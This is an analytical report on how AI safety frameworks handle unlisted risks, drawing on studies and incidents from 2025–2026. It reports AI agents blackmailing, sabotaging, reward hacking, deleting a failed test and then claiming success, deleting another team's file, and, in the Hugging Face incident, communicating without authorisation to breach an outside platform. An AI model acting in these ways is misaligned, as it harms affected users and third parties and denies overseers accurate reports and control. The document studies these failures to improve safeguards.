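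The legal dispute over ChatGPT's effects on users is much wider than this update. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

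These are allegations, not court findings. OpenAI's own account establishes that one version of the model, in use for a few days, reinforced negative emotions in ways the company had not intended, but it does not establish that the update injured anyone. Even if the states prove their claims, the harms would be cases of omission unless safeguards for other risks helped cause them.

### How far good training carries over

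Testing for a fault is useful only if developers can then correct it without leaving similar faults in place. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using three fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI system learns from company emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the system could use for blackmail. The other two offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime.

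Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average. The researchers first trained it further on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. They then tried examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. In a third, quite different set, a user faced a moral dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Additional training | Amount of data (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
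|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on moral dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples but used about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did best overall in an automated assessment that looked for many kinds of misconduct. Training on test-like examples did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can hide a problem from the test without removing much of it.

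The quality of the reasoning mattered. Claude produced the advice examples by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

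Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on examples similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations very unlike those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

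Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training used conversations in which Claude had no tools, while the blackmail test let it read and send emails. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training, behaviour in the tests improved faster, even though the model never needed to use them. A list of training situations can therefore be too narrow even if it covers the right harms.

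These results support omission rather than displacement. Training on test-like situations left other misconduct largely unchanged, but the researchers do not report that it got worse. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

Later experience at Anthropic seems to have been less encouraging. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of the company's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was giving a judgement in a note on the team's research priorities, not reporting a new experiment. His view is compatible with the May results if explaining reasons helps training generalize more widely, but not to every situation.

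### How far bad training carries over

Training a model on one kind of harmful behaviour can lead to other kinds. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended harmful acts, and others favoured AI ruling over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

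In August 2026 Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Training on Anthropic's test-like examples of good behavior did not generalize as widely as narrow training on bad behavior, possibly because examples generalize when they reveal something about the assistant's character. An assistant that secretly gives a customer dangerous code is probably malicious, but one that doesn't blackmail someone might be principled or might not have considered blackmail, so the second example reveals much less.

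An experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. Training on the same flawed code did not make the model misaligned elsewhere when the user in the examples requested it for a security class, which changed the assistant's apparent motive from malice to helpfulness. Kutasov and colleagues likewise got much better results when the examples included good reasons. But the two groups used different models, training data and tests, so their results do not prove that bad behaviour spreads more easily than good behaviour.

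If the effects of bad training on a narrow task can spread, a fault that nobody listed may affect more than that task. For example, a developer that accidentally rewards cheating on programming tasks could end up with a model that is less trustworthy in other work too.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Researchers use the term reward hacking for this kind of cheating, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the task was meant to require. The security company Gray Swan has tested 20 models for it in 25 scenarios as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

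Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, so a company whose model cheats often can also build one that cheats much less.

Agents also mislead people in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each appeared in about 2 per cent of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said the conversion was complete.

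Gray Swan classifies cheating under loss of control, one of its four catastrophic risks. Several of the safety frameworks and laws described earlier also name loss of control or misalignment, but deleting a colleague's file is far below their thresholds. They may therefore name this kind of failure but exclude most actual cases, which are too minor to meet the thresholds.

Cheating can also spoil the tests for listed risks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 passed 10 of 23 hacking puzzles but solved only 2 without any cheating. A developer that looked only at the passes would greatly overestimate the model's hacking ability and might introduce safeguards too early. That is safer than introducing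 them too late, but the developer would still not know what the model could do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when their agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

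Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four behaviours that contributed to the incident: cheating, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

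The incident spanned more than one of OpenAI's categories. The test measured only what the models could do in cybersecurity, a tracked category, but the failure lay in how the agents behaved when they got stuck. OpenAI's framework treated acting independently for long periods and undermining safeguards as research categories, which had no thresholds. Cheating to pass a test would usually count as an ordinary fault, but here it led to a serious cyberattack.

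Yet a longer list of harms might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI already had safeguards that could have limited it but had not applied them to this internal test. OpenAI later found that its production system and instructions could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Washington State's bisphenol rules have a similar gap, since they cover a whole class of chemicals but only in a few products.

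Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one training run for the main model involved, and that the training rewarded it. The company also believes that the unauthorised communication carried over from training agents to work together on shared tasks.

Once some agents cheat, others may copy them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no previous work. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Catching one agent may therefore do little good if the others can still see what it did.

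METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read about 1,300 long transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, since agents using Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions online in a British safety evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

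OpenAI has since extended monitoring to internal tests in which its more capable models use tools. It is also training agents to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. These changes address the faults that caused this incident, but OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble it.

### Does suppressing one failure cause another?

The flattery, the blackmail and the Hugging Face attack are all cases of omission, because checks or safeguards failed to cover a behaviour or a setting. In a case of displacement, suppressing one failure would increase another. This could happen when a developer blocks one shortcut but still rewards success. The model may then find another shortcut, just as manufacturers facing continuing demand may replace a restricted chemical with a near-equivalent.

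Kouremetis and colleagues come closest to testing this. They gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating, the second prohibited it, and the third listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. The models could cheat by searching the web for published solutions or by probing the computer system for the answer.

| Instructions | Tasks with any attempt to cheat | Web searches for solutions | Probing of the system |
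|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 161 | 15 |
| Cheating prohibited | 18.6% | 76 | 29 |
| Prohibited actions listed, with a penalty | 8.5% | 25 | 20 |

The last two columns count tasks, and some tasks involved both methods. The middle row covers only 21 models because one run failed.

Models cheated by web search on 136 fewer tasks under the third set of instructions than under the first, and probed the system on 5 more. The displacement ratio is 5 ÷ 136, or about 0.04, which is roughly one additional case of probing for every 27 fewer cases of cheating by web search. Seven models that had not probed the system before began to do so. The share of puzzles that models solved honestly rose from 26 to 34 per cent.

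This is weak evidence of slight displacement. The researchers ran each model only once on each puzzle under each set of instructions, so an increase of five could easily be chance. Both stricter sets of instructions also prohibited probing, so the models did not move to an unlisted behavior. In seven cases under the strictest instructions, a model mentioned the rule before breaking it.

A better test would include shortcuts that the instructions do not mention. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides such a test by planting detectable shortcuts in programming tasks and varying how much the instructions reveal about them. A warning about one shortcut could increase the use of another that it did not mention, which would be displacement, or reduce the use of both, which would be diffusion of benefits.

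Gray Swan's results offer a rough check on whether safeguards against weapons make models worse in other ways. Its tracker gives these figures for three recent models:

| Model | Bypass rate, chemical weapons | Bypass rate, biological weapons | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

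The bypass rate is the chance that a single attempt to get around the safeguards succeeds. The models with the lowest bypass rates cheat least here, whereas we might expect them to cheat most if stronger weapons safeguards caused more cheating. But a comparison of three models from two companies cannot establish whether safeguards affect cheating, since a company that is good at one kind of safety work may be good at others.

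## What could AI safeguards use besides a list, and at what cost?

Developers could supplement their lists with a duty to look for other risks, thresholds based on the amount of harm, open-ended tests, limits on general abilities, incident reports, or training on broad principles. Each would cover some harms that a list leaves out, but most are harder to measure than a named risk, and some would hinder much harmless use.

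### How far companies look beyond their lists

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

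Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. On finding previously unknown risks, nine of the twelve companies scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, suggested that red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour) might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of these three companies committed to a process for finding them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had promised a dedicated programme for identifying new categories of risk.

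Stelling and colleagues also criticised companies for not explaining why they leave some risks out. Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for justifying their exclusions. Without an explanation, an outsider cannot tell whether a company studied a risk and found it small or never looked at it, just as buyers cannot tell whether an unlisted chemical has been studied.

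The scores measure published promises, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A 2026 revision of the paper mentions Anthropic's rewritten policy but does not score it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, provides more recent evidence in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies up to 3 June. The index describes how each company looks for unknown risks but does not grade this separately. The table compares its findings with the institute's findings from November 2025.

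| Company | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No set process before release, though adversarial testing and bug bounties may help | No set process before release, but literature reviews, expert advice, monitoring and incident investigations |
| OpenAI | Adversarial testing, red-teaming and bug bounties | The same |
| Google | A promise to keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risks | The same promise, extended to "significant" risks |
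| Meta | Workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes | Workshops, and threat modelling for models with new capabilities |
| xAI | No specific process | No specific process |

The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had published no framework of their own. One of the index's seven expert reviewers complained of "no discussion of how risks are chosen".

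The index uses SaferAI's categories, so it is not a fully independent check on the earlier assessment. Still, it suggests that the near-zero scores were harsh on Meta, whose workshops do look for new dangers, though in a limited way. Bug bounties, by contrast, mostly reward people for finding security flaws, so they are unlikely to reveal a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

### A persuasive shopping assistant

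To compare the alternatives, suppose 200 million people use an AI shopping assistant. Without it, 5 per cent of them would buy a useless 50-dollar subscription in a given month. Its persuasion raises that to 6 per cent.

The assistant therefore causes 2 million extra purchases a month, and its users lose $1.2 billion a year. Hardly anyone loses enough to go to the police, and the developer never intended the harm. This is a near-equivalent of harmful manipulation, but each instance is far too mild to resemble the high-stakes cases Google's threshold covers.

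### A duty to look for other risks

The EU Code of Practice has the most developed duty of this kind. It specifies four risks, and companies that sign its safety chapter must also draw up their own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, gives examples, including risks to mental health, privacy, economic security and democratic processes, as well as sexual images made without consent, the harm that Grok's users caused.

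The company then considers the nature and source of each possible risk and decides which ones are "systemic". For each systemic risk, it must write scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and judge whether the risk is acceptable before release. An unlisted risk can therefore lead to much the same safeguards as a listed one.

The main weakness is that the company decides which risks count as systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The shopping assistant probably meets the last two conditions, since the Code treats a large number of users as a possible source of risk. But its developer could argue that advertisers and cheaper models also sell useless subscriptions, so the risk is not specific to advanced AI.

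Regulators would need to know enough to challenge that argument. When the experts who led the drafting finished their work in 2025, they warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and many more staff.

### Thresholds based on the size of the harm

A rule could instead apply to any harm above a certain size, whatever its cause. xAI's framework of August 2025 combines a size threshold with a short list of causes. It defines a catastrophic event as one that poses a real risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the definition covers only harm from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

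Without that restriction, a limit of 1 billion dollars a year would cover the shopping assistant. California's limit of the same amount would not, because it applies to single incidents. But if the annual limit applied to each product separately and the developer split the assistant into two products with 100 million users each, each would cause 600 million dollars of harm a year and fall below the limit.

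The developer would also have to predict the loss before release, which is much harder than adding it up afterwards. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from past component failures, but AI developers have little comparable history, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their estimates are therefore mostly qualitative. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in friends or doctors, have no obvious price.

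### Open-ended testing by outsiders

In open-ended risk identification, testers explore what a model does without starting from a fixed list of harms. They might give it unusual tasks, let it talk to many kinds of people or leave it running for days, and report anything worrying. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the EU Code, as an example for developers. It has separate sections on exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and how to use the findings.

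Companies that sign the Code must do some open-ended testing, but as part of analysing a risk they have already identified. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed. A company cannot normally make evaluators wait more than 30 business days to publish their findings.

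Outside testing is still less independent than this suggests. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google offer to pay their outside testers, and that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

Developers must also be willing to act on vague warnings. OpenAI did not do so when expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o. In the SaferAI assessment, no framework scored above 10 per cent for committing to use red-teaming results to update the company's account of possible harms.

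Testers would probably miss the harm done by the shopping assistant, because each conversation would look like ordinary sales talk. Researchers could look for it by randomly assigning people to the persuasive assistant or a neutral one and comparing what they bought. They would need about 8,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent in the share who buy, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A large company could afford the trial, but nobody would run it without already suspecting that the assistant sold people things they didn't need.

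### Safeguards on general abilities

Some abilities are useful for many kinds of harm. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, give the example of engineered pathogens. A model might help someone make one because it has practical knowledge of biology, can learn any skill quickly, or can plan and delegate long projects. A test of biological knowledge would miss the last two.

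A developer could require safeguards once a model can work unsupervised for a long time, whatever the task. The developer might monitor every action, limit which systems the model can reach and require a person to approve anything irreversible. This rule resembles a class-based chemical rule, and it would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face even though their assigned task was a test.

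The Code treats autonomy, long-range planning and the ability to evade oversight as possible sources of risk, but it does not attach a fixed safeguard to any of them. A fixed safeguard could make agents less useful, because customers buy them to work without supervision. Most agents would be writing software or booking travel, and a rule strict enough to stop an attack would slow that work too.

Limits on autonomy would also do nothing about the shopping assistant, which only has to talk. A threshold for persuasion might cover it, but the same ability helps a doctor's chatbot persuade patients to take their medicine, so the developer would still have to judge what the model was persuading people to do.

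### Incident reports and a fast route onto the list

A list can also grow as people report harm. Under the Code, companies must consider serious incidents and near misses when they identify risks. They must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if an incident suggests that one of their models poses unacceptable risks. They can gather evidence from user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and public forums.

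The oil industry uses investigations in a similar way, according to Collman and colleagues. An "unknown" risk is one the organisation did not expect, even if an individual employee knew about it. Once investigators find it, the company must document it, and managers must either approve a plan to reduce it or formally accept it.

Such a system needs to turn reports into safeguards quickly. The Code's drafters recommended regular updates, such as every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Companies can act much faster, as Anthropic did when it added filters for explosives. A regulator could make a new category temporary at first, as American drug officials did with chemical relatives of fentanyl, and let it expire unless further evidence supported it.

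But people have to be harmed, or nearly harmed, before anyone files a report. That is a serious weakness where the first incident could be a pandemic. The shopping assistant poses a different problem, because its victims may never realise that it influenced them. Banks might notice millions of similar refund requests, but only if somebody combined them and linked them to the assistant.

### Training on general principles

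Developers can also try to make the model recognise harms they have not listed. In Anthropic's experiments, advice on moral dilemmas reduced blackmail and sabotage, which suggests that this approach can work across quite different situations. A model that had learned to put its users' interests first might decline to recommend a useless subscription, even if nobody at the company had thought of that harm.

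This is the only one of the six options that could prevent the harm before anyone notices it. However, a developer that also rewarded the model for sales might undo the training, much as rewarding users' approval made GPT-4o flatter them. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute argued that in some of the worst harms so far, including suicides, alignment was arguably working "too well", because the models pleased their users.

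Principles are also hard to enforce, because no single test can establish that a model cares about its users, whereas a regulator can check whether a company ran a cyberattack test. Developers would still need other safeguards in case training on principles did not carry over to a new situation.

### The case for short lists

The Frontier Model Forum wants safety frameworks to focus on a few extreme risks, which it selects using criteria much like OpenAI's. Developers may not get a second chance with such risks, so it makes sense to devote the most resources to preventing them.

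Governments also broadly agree about these dangers, and many already have laws against weapons of mass destruction. They agree much less about what counts as unfair persuasion. A short list therefore gives companies in different countries a common starting point, and the forum expects them to add to it as evidence improves.

Named risks are also easier to measure, and rules about them are easier to enforce. A developer can run the same hacking test on each new model, and outsiders can compare the results with a published threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A court could more easily decide whether a company had run a promised test than whether it had searched hard enough for unknown dangers.

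However, companies do not fully deserve this defence. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify. Many rely on words such as "severe", which would be hard to enforce even for a named risk.

Short lists also limit the damage from refusing legitimate requests. The knowledge needed to develop drugs overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and people who defend computer systems must understand attacks. The Frontier Model Forum describes this conflict but does not estimate how much damage refusals do.

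A filter could block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that people ask a model 10 million questions about biology and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop 90 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,100 harmless questions for each dangerous one.

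Society might accept that drawback to prevent a pandemic, especially if vetted scientists could get around the filter, but it would not be worth accepting to prevent a 50-dollar purchase. This is a good argument against applying the strictest safeguards to every harm, but a much weaker one against looking for other harms, since a company can look for them without refusing anything.

### How much confidence a list can justify

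Collman and colleagues object more to the conclusions companies draw from the lists than to the lists themselves. Their essay was published in a series of personal views by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of highly advanced AI. Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks, all of which the companies have since replaced.

Their argument starts from the fact that the dangers people can describe are neither complete nor a representative sample of all dangers. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a threshold on the list may well have crossed others that nobody wrote down, and safeguards for the listed ability may not work for those. A company that has dealt with every threat it knows about therefore can't claim that the total risk is low.

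Collman and colleagues' main counter-example was persuasion. Anthropic's policy at the time required a compelling case that no untested threat posed a substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough. They argued that poor understanding is a reason for more caution, and that Anthropic should have estimated the risk or shown that it was small.

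That criticism was sound, and events have partly supported it. By March 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, with two exploratory levels, to a separate framework for complying with the law. This also shows that companies can correct a list. But those levels concern large campaigns to influence people, so they probably still wouldn't cover the shopping assistant.

The essay's remedy is harder to accept in full. The essay proposes that developers publish numerical estimates of the total risk, including from dangers nobody has identified, and stop if it is too high. It accepts that such a number may be a guess but argues that publishing it would at least let others challenge it. It also says that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI, which many developers reject. There is so little evidence to settle the matter that two honest companies could publish very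 different numbers.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. A developer could use the same method to make a more modest estimate, by asking two teams to search separately for unlisted risks. If one found 20, the other found 15 and 10 were the same, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The teams would have found 25 between them, leaving about 5 undiscovered.

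This method assumes that the teams work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Two teams with similar training would tend to miss the same risks, so the true number would probably be higher than the estimate. But if their findings hardly overlapped, the company would still have good reason to think its list was far from complete.
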